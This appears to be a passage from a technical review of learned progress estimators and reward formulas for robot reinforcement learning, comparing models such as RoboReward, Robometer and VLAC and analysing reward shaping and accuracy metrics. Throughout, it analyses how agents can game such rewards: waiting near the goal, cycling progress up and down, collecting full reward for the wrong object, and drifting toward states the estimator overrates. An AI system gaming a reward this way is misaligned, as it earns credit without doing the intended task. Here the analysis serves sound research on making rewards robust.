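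Training on comparisons between moments doesn't work without time labels. A version trained only on the comparisons scored almost every frame near 0, and its scores varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, too little to be a useful reward. In a test on failed attempts, the version trained on both satisfied only 54% of the marked comparisons, up from 42% with time labels alone, so it still missed many setbacks.

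### Changing the instruction or the ending

Most of the videos in RoboReward are successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment. Lee and colleagues turn them into failures in two ways, both of which keep the frames in their original order.

The first is to change the instruction. A VLM describes the video, and a language model proposes instructions that the same video would fulfill only partly or not at all. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. The second is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. A VLM then checks each example and discards those whose score doesn't fit a written scale:

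| Score | State at the end of the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, with major or multiple requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

RoboReward learns to give one such score to a whole video. Its 45,072 training examples also include real attempts by robot policies from RoboArena, a project where people score how well each attempt went. On a benchmark with human-checked labels, the 8-billion-parameter version had an average error of 0.67 levels, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini had an average error of 0.69.

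To measure the effect of the artificial failures, Lee and colleagues trained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version with and without them.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| No shortened videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| No shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.45 | 0.80 |

The artificial failures greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made no difference on RoboArena, the part with real failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real failures, which all come from one type of robot, are too narrow for a general model. That may be true, but the rest of the benchmark also favors artificial failures, because its videos all come from successful demonstrations and every low score there comes from changing the instruction or shortening the video. A model that has seen only successes from these sources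 could also learn to give a 5 to any video that resembles them. The table therefore doesn't show that artificial failures help a model recognize real failures on other robots.

Shortened videos avoid the impossible motions of reversed ones, but they show only unfinished tasks, not progress being lost. Videos paired with a different instruction show a robot competently doing the wrong task.

RoboReward was still useful as a reward. Lee and colleagues used it to score a real robot arm's attempts, only at the end of each one, and measured success over 20 trials per task. Practice with these scores raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Success reached 75% and 90% when a person judged the attempts instead, but only 10% and 45% when the judge was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics.

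Liang and colleagues compared RoboReward with Robometer. On their new recordings, Robometer scored 0.64 for ranking, and the better of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so most of its lead came from the larger dataset. The measure also gives no credit for ties, which puts a model with only five possible scores at a disadvantage.

The difference was larger when a real robot practiced with these rewards. On a simple task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a task with two stages, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, a mistake that its training with changed instructions should have helped it avoid. The robot therefore received a full reward for the wrong behavior, and it couldn't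 correct that behavior because the top score also ended the attempt.

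## Turning a progress score into a reward

ReWiND uses the progress score itself as the reward at each step, while TimeRewarder uses the predicted change in progress since the previous step. This choice affects what a robot learns even if every score is correct.

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf. Its progress score starts at 0 and is always accurate, and the attempt ends when the score reaches 1. The robot could behave in three ways:

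- *Finish:* it gains 0.1 at every step and succeeds in 10 steps.
- *Wait:* it gains 0.1 at every step up to 0.9, then holds the mug beside the shelf for 50 steps.
- *Cycle:* it reaches 0.5 in five steps, then lowers and lifts the mug 27 times, so its score alternates between 0.4 and 0.5.

The table shows the total reward for each behavior under four formulas, where p is the score before a step and p′ is the score after it. The last row uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, which makes a reward count 1% less for each step of delay. The other rows sum the rewards without discounting.

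| Reward for each step | Finish | Wait | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself, p′ | 5.5 | 49.5 | 25.8 |
| Gains only, max(0, p′ − p) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Signed difference, p′ − p | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Discounted difference, γp′ − p | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

### Rewards for waiting and for going in circles

If the reward is the score itself, a robot earns 45 by waiting for 50 steps at 0.9, but only 5.5 from the whole successful attempt. Finishing would be the better choice only if success brought a bonus of more than 44. Waiting earns more because success ends the attempt, so the robot stops receiving reward. If every attempt lasted 59 steps, a robot that finished early would keep earning 1 per step and end with 54.5, more than it could get by waiting.

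*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, rewards changes in progress and adds a one-time bonus for each completed part of the task. It does not reward achieved states, because a bulb stays in its socket once the robot has screwed it in, and a reward for that state would accumulate until time ran out.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning a progress score into a reward on simulated robot tasks. A language model wrote code that calculated progress from the simulator's state. When this score was used directly as the reward, the total reward per attempt kept rising during training, but the success rate rose and then fell. The code used exact positions, so misread images can't explain the drop. Training was stable when the reward was the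 discounted difference between successive scores plus a success bonus.

Rewarding increases in the progress score without penalizing decreases removes the incentive to wait, but it creates an incentive to undo work and repeat it. Each time the score drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and rises back, the agent earns another 0.1, without limit. In a 1998 example, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving toward the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

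If only increases in a learned estimator's score are rewarded, a robot may collect reward without moving. For example, if the score of a motionless scene alternates between 0.50 and 0.51, the robot receives a reward of 0.01 every other step.

### What remains after signed differences cancel

Signed differences solve both problems, because every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once:

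(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p₀.

The total reward is the final score minus the starting score, whatever the scores in between. If the estimator wrongly scores the fifth step of the successful attempt as 0.8 instead of 0.5, that step earns 0.4 and the next one loses 0.2. Both steps get the wrong credit, but the total is still 1.

An error in the final score doesn't cancel. If the estimator scores a mug on the wrong shelf at 0.95 and a mug on the right shelf at 0.90, the robot receives 0.05 more reward for putting it on the wrong shelf. Training will then favor the wrong shelf, however accurate the earlier scores are.

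The step-by-step rewards still carry information that their total lacks. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training software agents, credits each step with the outcome reward plus the progress made from the start of that step to the end of the attempt. Suppose an attempt's scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0. Without the outcome reward, the three steps receive 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The second step, which lost progress, gets the least credit even though the attempt succeeded.

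Discounting complicates the cancellation. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), Tan, Chen and colleagues show that with a discount factor, signed differences add up to

−p₀ + (1 − γ) Σ γ^{t−1} p_t + γ^{T−1} p_T,

where the sum runs over the steps before the last. They argue that the middle term rewards a robot for staying in a high-scoring state, and call this a "semantic trap."

That description is misleading because a step that leaves the score unchanged earns exactly 0. With γ at 0.99, finishing the mug task earns 0.96 in total, and waiting at a score of 0.9 earns 0.86. Ghasemipour and colleagues, whose reward is the drop in the predicted number of steps remaining, rearrange the same kind of sum. Because their score is a negative number of steps, the middle term is a penalty for being far from the goal. The two descriptions fit the same reward, so neither shows that an agent gains by waiting.

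Signed differences can discourage risk. Suppose the progress score is 0.9 and the final push of the mug onto the shelf succeeds 80% of the time, raising the score to 1. Otherwise the mug falls and the score drops to 0.3. The average change is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04, so the robot earns more reward by not trying. An additional reward of 1 for success raises the average reward for trying to 0.76.

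### The shaping theorem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a reward of the fourth type can be added to a task without changing which policies are best. As Klassen presents it, the theorem starts with the task's true reward R and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after an action and Φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state. Every policy that is optimal for R + F is then optimal for R, and the reverse is also true. This holds under three conditions:

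- Φ is a fixed function of the state.
- γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses in training.
- Φ is zero in the state that ends the attempt.

Under these conditions, the added rewards from state s onward always total −Φ(s). Suppose the mug's score is 0.5, and one grip leads to success 80% of the time and another 60%. If we ignore the small effect of the discount, shaping lowers their values from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.1. The first grip still has the higher value because shaping subtracts 0.5 from both.

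Breaking the third condition can reverse which choice is better. Suppose a robot can either stop safely at a progress score of 0.9 without succeeding, or try a move that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends the attempt at a score of 0. Success earns a reward of 1 and raises the score to 1. If the final score counts, stopping is worth 0.9 and trying is worth 0.4 × (1 + 1), or 0.8. If the final potential is zero, stopping is worth 0 and trying is worth 0.4. These values omit the starting score, which is subtracted equally from both options.

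The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly an agent will find it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues include a proof that shaping in Q-learning, a standard learning rule, has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial value estimates. So a progress score close to the true value gives the agent a head start, but if the score is misleading, the agent has to unlearn it.

### Where learned estimators break the conditions

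Many estimators use more than the current state. *Event2Reward*'s model takes the starting image and five recent ones as input, so the same scene can have different scores depending on how the robot reached it. This alone doesn't invalidate the theorem, because "state" can be defined to include all the estimator's inputs. But if the policy and its value function receive only the current image, they can't determine which score the next reward will subtract, so learning is noisier.

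Refitting is a more direct violation because it changes Φ during training. Rewards calculated before and after an update then come from different functions, so old and new scores may not cancel.

Estimators also usually give the last state a score well above zero. Tan and colleagues prove that their shaping reward preserves the best policy, but they assume that an attempt never ends, so the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), shrinks to zero. For an attempt that ends after 100 steps with γ at 0.99 and a score of 0.9, that term is still 0.33. *Event2Reward* instead sets the potential to zero in terminal states. If a robot fails permanently at a score of 0.9, its last reward is −0.9, which cancels the credit for partial progress.

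When the final potential is zero, the discounted differences sum to zero for all three behaviors in the table. The progress score then no longer favors finishing over waiting, so another reward has to. Under the theorem, the best policy for R stays the best, but without R every policy is equally good. A simulator, a sensor or a person therefore has to report whether the attempt succeeded.

Tan and colleagues give their robot a success reward of 1 when their own estimator's score reaches 0.95. The theorem then preserves the best policy for reaching that score, which may not be the best policy for the task.

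Some methods deliberately break the third condition. If no attempt succeeds, setting the final potential to zero gives every attempt from the same start the same total reward, so a training rule that compares whole attempts can't learn from them. *Tev* (2026), which also trains software agents, therefore keeps credit for partial progress. Its progress score is 1 only when a program confirms success, so every success still outscores every failure. *ProCredit* also counts the final score and adds a separate outcome reward. It includes a proof that the best policies stay the same when the task is solvable. But if even the best policy fails often, ranking successes above failures isn't enough. In the example with the risky move, a success gets 2 and a failure at most 0.9, but stopping safely still has the higher average reward.

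### Predicting the change directly

Some estimators, like TimeRewarder, predict changes in progress without scoring each state first. Another is VLAC, introduced in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Given a task description and two images, it outputs how much closer to completion the task is in the second image than in the first.

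The model's training labels come from the timing of frames in successful videos. For frames i and j of a video with T frames, the label is (j − i)/(T − i), the change as a share of the time left after frame i. In a 100-frame video, the label for going from frame 60 to frame 80 is 20/40, or 0.5. Training uses each pair in both orders. The label is 0 if the two frames differ by less than 1% of their pixels or if they are paired with a description of another task. The training data includes more than 3,000 hours of human video and 1,200 hours of robot recordings.

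These relative changes don't add up to the final score minus the starting score. If the score rises from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, the reward is 0.10 for the first step and 1.00 for the last, and the total is 2.9. Small errors in the model's output can also let an agent gain reward by repeatedly making and undoing the same progress. The correct values for going from 0.4 to 0.5 and back are +0.17 and −0.20, so each cycle should reduce the total reward by 0.03. If the model outputs −0.15 instead of −0.20, each cycle increases it by about 0.02.

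Zhai and colleagues used VLAC's output as the step-by-step reward for real robots. Across four tasks, such as unfolding a mat and scooping rice, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. With help from people, such as extra demonstrations at difficult points, the best variant averaged 98%. Each figure comes from only ten trials per task, and all the runs used VLAC's reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much better it is than a reward for success alone. They also report that the scale of the rewards drifted when they trained on several tasks at once.

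### Hops and their errors

Tan and colleagues also predict relative changes, which they call *hops*, but use a different denominator for lost progress. A forward hop is the gain divided by the distance left, and a backward hop is the loss divided by the distance already covered:

- forward: H = (p′ − p)/(1 − p)
- backward: H = (p′ − p)/p

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Going back is a hop of −0.2/0.8, or −0.25. Paying for hops directly would therefore be a serious mistake, since each round trip would earn 0.25. The system first turns them back into a progress score:

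- forward: p′ = p + H(1 − p)
- backward: p′ = p + Hp

Three forward hops of 0.5 take the score from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Each hop covers a fraction of the remaining distance to 1 or 0, so the score always stays between 0 and 1.

The chained score can still be badly wrong. Suppose a robot stands still at a true progress of 0.5 and the model outputs a hop of 0.02 at every step. After 50 steps, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.82. After 114 steps, it passes 0.95, which would count as success. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues identify this buildup of errors as a general weakness of chained comparisons. *Agentic-VLA* (2026) uses shorter chains, with one VLAC comparison between the start and end of each subgoal.

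To limit drift, Tan and colleagues average three estimates. The first adds the latest hop to the previous score. The second compares the current images directly with the starting images, and the third compares them directly with images of the finished task. In the example, if both direct comparisons correctly give 0.5, the average settles at about 0.505 instead of climbing. An optional consistency check shrinks updates when the two direct comparisons disagree.

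In a test on three real-robot tasks, averaging all three estimates led to 85.0% success. Success fell to 70.0% with the chained estimate alone, 65.7% with only the comparison to the start, and 62.5% with only the comparison to the goal. The chained estimate was therefore the best of the three by itself, although Tan and colleagues emphasize the danger of drift.

These estimates come from a vision-language model trained on 35 million image pairs from about 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and human video. Annotators marked the boundaries between subtasks, and each subtask received an equal share of the progress scale. The model takes several camera views as input at once, and one human demonstration is enough to adapt it to a new task.

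### Did shaping help?

Tan and colleagues compared their shaped reward with one given only for success. The last column gives the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate.

| Tasks | Reward | Final success | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 simulated | Success only | 79.9% | 560 |
| 10 simulated | Shaped | 81.0% | 395 |
| 8 real | Success only | 68.0% | 183 |
| 8 real | Shaped | 95.2% | 150 |

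In simulation, the shaped reward sped up learning but barely changed the final result, as the theorem would suggest for an agent with enough practice. The gain on real robots was much larger, but the two groups there also used different learning algorithms, so the reward may explain only part of that gain.

When the researchers removed the shaping rule, success on the three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robot tended to stop in "good-enough" states. They see this as proof of the semantic trap. But the plain-difference reward they describe has no success bonus, so the test probably removed the bonus as well as the discount. With γ near 1, the discount changes each reward very little, so the missing bonus is a more likely cause. Without it, a robot has little reason to risk the last step.

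*Event2Reward* provides a more controlled comparison. It trains policies on 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark, with the same starting policy and amount of practice for every reward. Each column is a group of ten tasks.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
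| With Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Event2Reward helped on all four groups of tasks, while Robo-Dopamine and Robometer helped on some and hurt on others. Robometer lowered success on the Goal tasks by ten points, so progress rewards can slow learning even when added to a true success signal. Robo-Dopamine was at a disadvantage because it adapted to each task from one demonstration, while the other two estimators had an average of 20 recordings per task.

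On real robots, 30 minutes of practice with Event2Reward led to 60.0% success on three insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% for the success reward alone. On three easier tasks, the success rates were 90.0% and 66.7%.

### Time pressure and automatic endings

Without a discount, signed differences give the same total reward whether the robot finishes in 10 steps or 1,000. A small penalty per step favors finishing sooner. At 0.005 per step, a successful mug attempt scores 0.95 if it takes 10 steps and 0.71 if it takes 59. But if the penalty is too large, the robot may learn to give up. At 0.02 per step, a 100-step task gives 1 in progress reward and 2 in penalties, for a total of −1, so a robot that can end the attempt early by knocking the mug off the table scores higher by doing so.

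Discounting also favors finishing sooner. Ghasemipour and colleagues use a γ of 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value. In their tests on LanguageTable, a robot benchmark, practice with this reward raised success from 45% to 75% with only 10% more robot time. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised success only to 60%.

The discounted difference gives a negative reward whenever the progress score stays the same above zero. With γ at 0.99, a step that leaves the score at 0.9 has a reward of −0.009. Even useful steps can have negative rewards. In a 500-step task, a step that raises the score from 0.500 to 0.502 has a reward of −0.003, compared with −0.005 for standing still.

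Finally, a person or the system has to decide when an attempt is over. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that without an automatic ending, much of the collected data would show a robot sitting idle after it has finished. Their system stops when the predicted number of remaining steps falls below a small threshold, which they found more reliable than training a separate success detector. VLAC instead outputs a yes or no for whether the robot has completed the task. For training, frames from the first 80% of a successful video are labeled unfinished and those from the last 5% finished. The frames in between have no label because the exact moment of completion is uncertain.

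If such a detector wrongly signals success, it can do more harm than an ordinary scoring error because it also ends the attempt. This happened when RoboReward gave its top score for picking up the wrong object. The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues also ended attempts once Robometer predicted success, and wrong-drawer failures increased.

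## Whether progress scores are accurate

An estimator that is accurate in one respect may be inaccurate in another. For example, it can put the frames of a video in perfect order and still give every frame the wrong score, or rank a failed attempt below a successful one without detecting when the failure happened. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as several separate properties: whether the score's level is correct, whether scores follow the order of events, whether better attempts score higher, whether the score depends on the instruction, and whether the model detects when it can't judge progress.

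### The level of the score

Suppose an estimator gives a score p̂ to each of n frames, and p is a frame's true progress. The two usual measures of *calibration* are

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |p̂ − p|

mean squared error = (1/n) Σ (p̂ − p)².

Squaring gives more weight to large errors.

Both measures can be misleading about rewards. Suppose progress rises by 0.01 per step in the middle of a task. One estimator's scores are all 0.10 too low, while another's alternate between 0.02 too high and 0.02 too low. The first has five times the absolute error, but the differences between its consecutive scores are all correct. The second's differences alternate between −0.03 and +0.05, so it penalizes half of the useful steps.

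Chen and colleagues, who built SARM2, compared it with two general-purpose models, TOPReward and Robometer. They measured errors on ten held-out demonstrations for each of SARM2's ten tasks, and used the same two sets of 36 rollouts as in their other tests. They also tested Robometer after 2,000 steps of further training on the ten tasks.

| Estimator | Squared error, five conventional tasks | Squared error, five unusual tasks | Squared error, all ten | Shorts rollouts sorted correctly (of 36) | Whiteboard rollouts sorted correctly (of 36) |
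|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 14 | 10 |
| Robometer | 0.067 | 0.113 | 0.093 | 22 | 16 |
| Robometer, further trained | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 30 | 18 |
| ReWiND | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 21 | 22 |
| SARM2 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 33 | 30 |

If the test labels follow elapsed time, as SARM2's training labels do, always answering 0.5 would give a mean squared error of 0.083. Without further training, neither general-purpose model beat that overall, though Robometer did on the conventional tasks. On the rollouts, where random guessing would get about 12 right, TOPReward did little better than chance on shorts and slightly worse on the whiteboard. Its classification scores were −0.22 on shorts and −0.44 on the whiteboard, compared with 0.22 and −0.11 for Robometer. Chen and colleagues found that both models mostly erred by scoring rollouts too high.

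The comparison favors SARM2. Its developers ran the test, and they had trained it on the same ten tasks with the same kind of label. TOPReward had no such training, and its error also depends on how its raw output, a log-probability, is converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's headline figure, an 80% reduction in error, is relative to the two models that weren't trained on these tasks. Relative to ReWiND, which was, the reduction is 44%.

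The further-trained Robometer is a fairer comparison, though the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights because training the whole model was impractical. They conclude that it still does worse than every model trained from scratch on these tasks. That is true of the demonstrations, but on shorts it sorted 30 rollouts correctly and ReWiND only 21. Choosing between the two by their errors on demonstrations would have favored ReWiND, which was less accurate on shorts rollouts.

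RoboReward's benchmark also measures how far a model's scores are from the correct ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model's average error is 0.67, clearly better than the 1.2 it would get by always answering 3 if the five grades were equally common. But average error treats mistaking a 1 for a 2 the same as mistaking a 4 for a 5, and only the second mistake gives a robot full reward for unfinished work.

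A change of camera can also make the level of a progress score less accurate. Zhang and colleagues, who built ProgressLM, tested 14 models on 3,325 images from 240 robot recordings, with a demonstration of the task for reference. When the image and the demonstration came from different cameras instead of the same one, GPT-5's average error rose from 14.6 to 20.5, and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model rose from 21.4 to 45.7. An error measured with one camera position therefore may not apply to a robot whose camera is in a different position.

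### The order of frames

The usual measure of agreement with frame order is Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between a frame's rank by time and its rank by score, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The measure is 1 if the scores always rise, −1 if they always fall and about 0 if they are random. The size of the scores doesn't matter, so a model whose scores rise steadily from only 0.01 to 0.05 during a successful attempt still gets a 1.

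A clock also has a perfect rank correlation with time, although it uses no information about the task. Suppose five frames from the two-mug episode show the start, one mug on the shelf, the second mug almost there, the second mug back on the table, and both mugs on the shelf. Reasonable scores would be 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 1. Their rank correlation with time is only 0.82, lower than the clock's, because they correctly fall when the mug drops.

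Chen and colleagues, who developed TOPReward, built ManiRewardBench to test progress estimates on real robots. Its 130 tasks, performed on four types of robot, include folding a towel, pouring tea, rotating a marker by 45 degrees and pushing puzzle pieces together to spell "GO." Annotators marked when each subtask starts and ends, and these marks provide the progress labels. The progress test uses 497 successful episodes from 113 of the tasks.

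TOPReward, using the smaller Qwen model, had the lowest average absolute error, 0.13, compared with 0.16 for Robometer and 0.39 for GVL with the same Qwen model. Its scores also agreed best with frame order. In the SARM2 comparison, by contrast, TOPReward used a Qwen model of the same size and came last. The two comparisons used different tasks and also treated the scores differently. On ManiRewardBench, the researchers rescaled TOPReward's scores after each episode, as they do for its progress curves. Progress in a successful episode runs from 0 to 1, so rescaling supplies the correct endpoints even if the raw scores did not.

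Each team's estimator came first in that team's own test. Neither result shows how well TOPReward's raw scores track progress on failed attempts. Even on successful attempts, TOPReward's average agreement with frame order ranged from 0.44 to 0.98 across the 33 Open X-Embodiment datasets.

### Better and worse attempts

Kendall's tau, the ranking score in the Robometer tests, compares attempts in pairs. If C pairs are in the right order and D are in the wrong order, its value for n attempts without ties is

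τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

A value of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order. When the only labels are success and failure, a common alternative is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Both measures ignore the gaps between scores. Suppose a failure, a partial success and a full success score 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. The ranking is perfect, but a system that declares success above 0.8 would accept all three.

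ManiRewardBench includes a separate test of telling success from failure, with 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. TOPReward reached an AUC of 0.94 with the smaller Qwen model and 0.97 with the larger one, compared with 0.93 for Robometer's success output. GVL reached only 0.73 when the researchers used its agreement with frame order to indicate success.

TOPReward's result combines its progress score with a separate judgment of success. Chen and colleagues calculated how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" grew between the start and end of each video. They also asked the model whether the whole video showed a success, then put both measures on a common scale across all 279 attempts and combined them. This is a good way to sort a finished collection of attempts, but a robot can't use it at every step.

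It is hard to give failures precise scores because there is usually no true progress value to compare with. Rewarding DINO avoids this problem by using simulated tasks that already have handwritten rewards. Krack and colleagues trained it on camera images from 24 tasks to predict which of two states has the higher reward. The recordings came from expert and random policies, and the experts switched to random actions after solving a task, so the data also include completed tasks being undone.

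On new recordings of these tasks, the model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. Accuracy was lower for smaller differences, as one would expect, but also for larger ones. Krack and colleagues explain that two images can look almost the same while their rewards are far apart, for example just before and just after an object slips from the gripper.

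Within single attempts, the model ordered frames much better for expert policies than for random policies, whose rewards stay low and differ only slightly. This matters for reinforcement learning from scratch, because an untrained policy behaves more like a random policy than an expert one.

A poor reference can also make an estimator look worse than it is. Krack and colleagues tested the model on closing a drawer after training it on opening one. Its accuracy on pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. But on expert attempts alone, Kendall's tau fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The researchers blame the handwritten reward for closing, which stays near zero in almost all the random attempts, while the model's scores still vary.

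Krack and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence was justified. They converted the difference between two scores, s₀ and s₁, into a probability that the first state is better:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₀ − s₁)/c)),

where c is a constant that controls how quickly confidence grows. They then grouped pairs by predicted probability and calculated the *expected calibration error*,

Σ (n_b/N) |a_b − q_b|,

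where n_b of the N pairs are in group b, q_b is their average predicted probability and a_b is the share in which the first state really is better. The error was 0.043 with a single fitted constant and 0.001 with a more flexible curve. Krack and colleagues fitted both on part of the evaluation data and tested them on the rest, so the values may not hold for other tasks.

A model can have a low error of this kind without being able to tell states apart. If the pairs come in random order, a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated. The result also concerns only comparisons between states, so a progress score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of the task is done.

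### Does the instruction matter?

A separate test of the instruction is necessary because the clock gives the same scores whether the instruction is to open the drawer or to close it.

Chen and colleagues took videos of 20 tasks and scored each one against all 20 instructions. They converted the scores to positive weights and rescaled the resulting table until every row and column added up to 1. If Mᵢᵢ is the weight for video i with its own instruction, the measure is the average of these matching entries:

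(1/20) Σ Mᵢᵢ.

A perfect match scores 1, and a model that ignores the instruction scores 0.05. TOPReward scored 0.42 with the smaller Qwen model and 0.38 with the larger one, while Robometer scored 0.15. All three respond to the instruction, but even the best puts less than half of the weight on the correct instruction.

Part of the gap between TOPReward and Robometer may come from the different scales of their outputs, because squaring all the weights would usually raise a model's result without changing which instruction it ranks first.

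Rescaling can also hide a serious bias. Suppose a model's scores for "stack the cubes" are ten times too high on every video. Rescaling the table removes this factor, so the bias doesn't affect the model's result. But a robot rewarded with the original scores for stacking cubes could earn a high reward for doing something else.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes the right answer is that progress can't be judged. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists several reasons, including hidden objects, missing history and vague goals. ProgressLM's benchmark tests a narrower case, in which the image and the demonstration don't match because Zhang and colleagues edited one or the other.

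Two rates are necessary to judge the results:

- detection rate = unanswerable cases rejected / all unanswerable cases
- false rejection rate = answerable cases rejected / all answerable cases.

A model can get a perfect detection rate by always answering "N/A", or a perfect false rejection rate by never answering it. Most of the tested models were closer to never answering it and gave scores even when the image and demonstration didn't match. ProgressLM was among the best at detecting such cases.

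InternVL3.5, a 38-billion-parameter model, also had a fairly high detection rate, but it rejected 38% of the answerable cases. With picture demonstrations, nearly all the false rejections came from a change of camera. The model rejected 0.5% of answerable images when the camera was the same and 51% when it was different. It had apparently learned to reject unfamiliar views, which is different from recognizing an impossible question. ProgressLM has a milder version of this problem, with false rejection rates of 0.1% for the same camera and 12% for a different one.

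### Ordering the actions of language agents

Video with progress labels is often unavailable for agents that work through text or software, so researchers usually judge a step-by-step signal by training an agent with it and measuring the agent's success. This is expensive, and a good result may come from the training setup rather than the signal.

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *QVal*, propose a test that needs no training. They compare a signal's scores for actions with the long-run values of those actions under a strong reference policy. These are the Q-values from the definition of advantage. A signal f is perfectly aligned if

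f(s,a) > f(s,b) whenever Q(s,a) > Q(s,b).

Suppose a phone agent sees a list of search results. Tapping the right article has a Q-value of 0.95, scrolling down has 0.90 and closing the app has 0.60. A signal that scores the three actions 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 ranks them correctly, although its numbers are far too low.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 21 methods from seven families in four environments with six open-weight models. The families include one based on a model's own confidence and another based on similarities between learned representations. Simple prompting consistently beat the recently published methods, and methods from the same family tended to perform similarly. Both findings held across model sizes and observation types.

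A more elaborate signal is not necessarily a better one, but the test's result depends on the choice of reference policy. A strong policy can reopen the app and finish the task, so closing it does little harm, whereas a weaker agent might never recover. Setlur and colleagues found the same difficulty with provers that are too strong to distinguish good steps from bad ones. The test also takes place before training, so it can't detect errors that appear only once an agent has learned to raise its score.

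### Which kind of accuracy each use needs

| Use | What has to be right | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering demonstrations or choosing the best attempt | The order of attempts at the same task | The level of the scores and the gaps between them |
| Rewarding progress differences | The direction and size of small changes, and the final level | An error that is the same at every step |
| Ending an attempt at a cutoff | The level near the cutoff | Errors far from the cutoff |
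| Deciding when to call for help | The chance of success, and whether the model can judge the scene | The exact share of work done |

Ranking is the easiest requirement to meet, and several estimators already rank well enough to help people sort recordings. Zhang and colleagues caution that filtering well does not show that an estimator is calibrated. They also note that an uncalibrated reward can still help a policy, and that a calibrated estimator can be too noisy or too slow for control.

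Rewards are more demanding because both the local changes and the final level matter. Agreement with frame order tests neither. Average error tests the level, but it can hide noise between neighboring frames, as well as rare large errors that a policy may learn to exploit. A better test for a step-by-step reward would measure the error in the change over k frames:

(1/n) Σ |(p̂ₜ₊ₖ − p̂ₜ) − (pₜ₊ₖ − pₜ)|.

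The tests of R²VLM included a measure of this kind, which separated the models much more clearly than their overall errors did. Such a measure still has to include failed attempts, because a model that always predicts the average rate of progress can score well on smooth demonstrations.

The most informative test of a progress estimator used as a monitor would be to plot its scores against observed success rates. If 100 rollouts reach a score of 0.7 and 45 of them go on to succeed, the score may accurately measure how much of the work is done, but it is a poor estimate of the chance of finishing. The plot would also change with the policy.

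Two of the studies come close to such a test. Krack and colleagues plot predicted probabilities against observed frequencies, but these are probabilities that one state is better than another. Chen and colleagues compare SARM2's scores with the outcomes of real rollouts, but their rule requires the whole rollout, including its final score. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well a score partway through predicts success.

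## Frozen and refitted estimators

Tests on recorded attempts measure an estimator before any policy has trained against it. Once training starts, the policy changes which states the estimator has to score. Researchers call the gap between the behavior an estimator learned from and the behavior it must score *distribution shift*. It grows in four steps:

1. The estimator learns from demonstrations. Training corrects its errors on the states in them, but nothing constrains its scores elsewhere.
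2. The policy visits other states. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, point out that a policy's early actions are close to random, so its rollouts soon stop resembling the demonstrations.
3. Training makes the policy more likely to return to states with high scores, including states that the estimator overrates.
4. The next rollouts contain more of the overrated states, so the data drift further from what the estimator knows.

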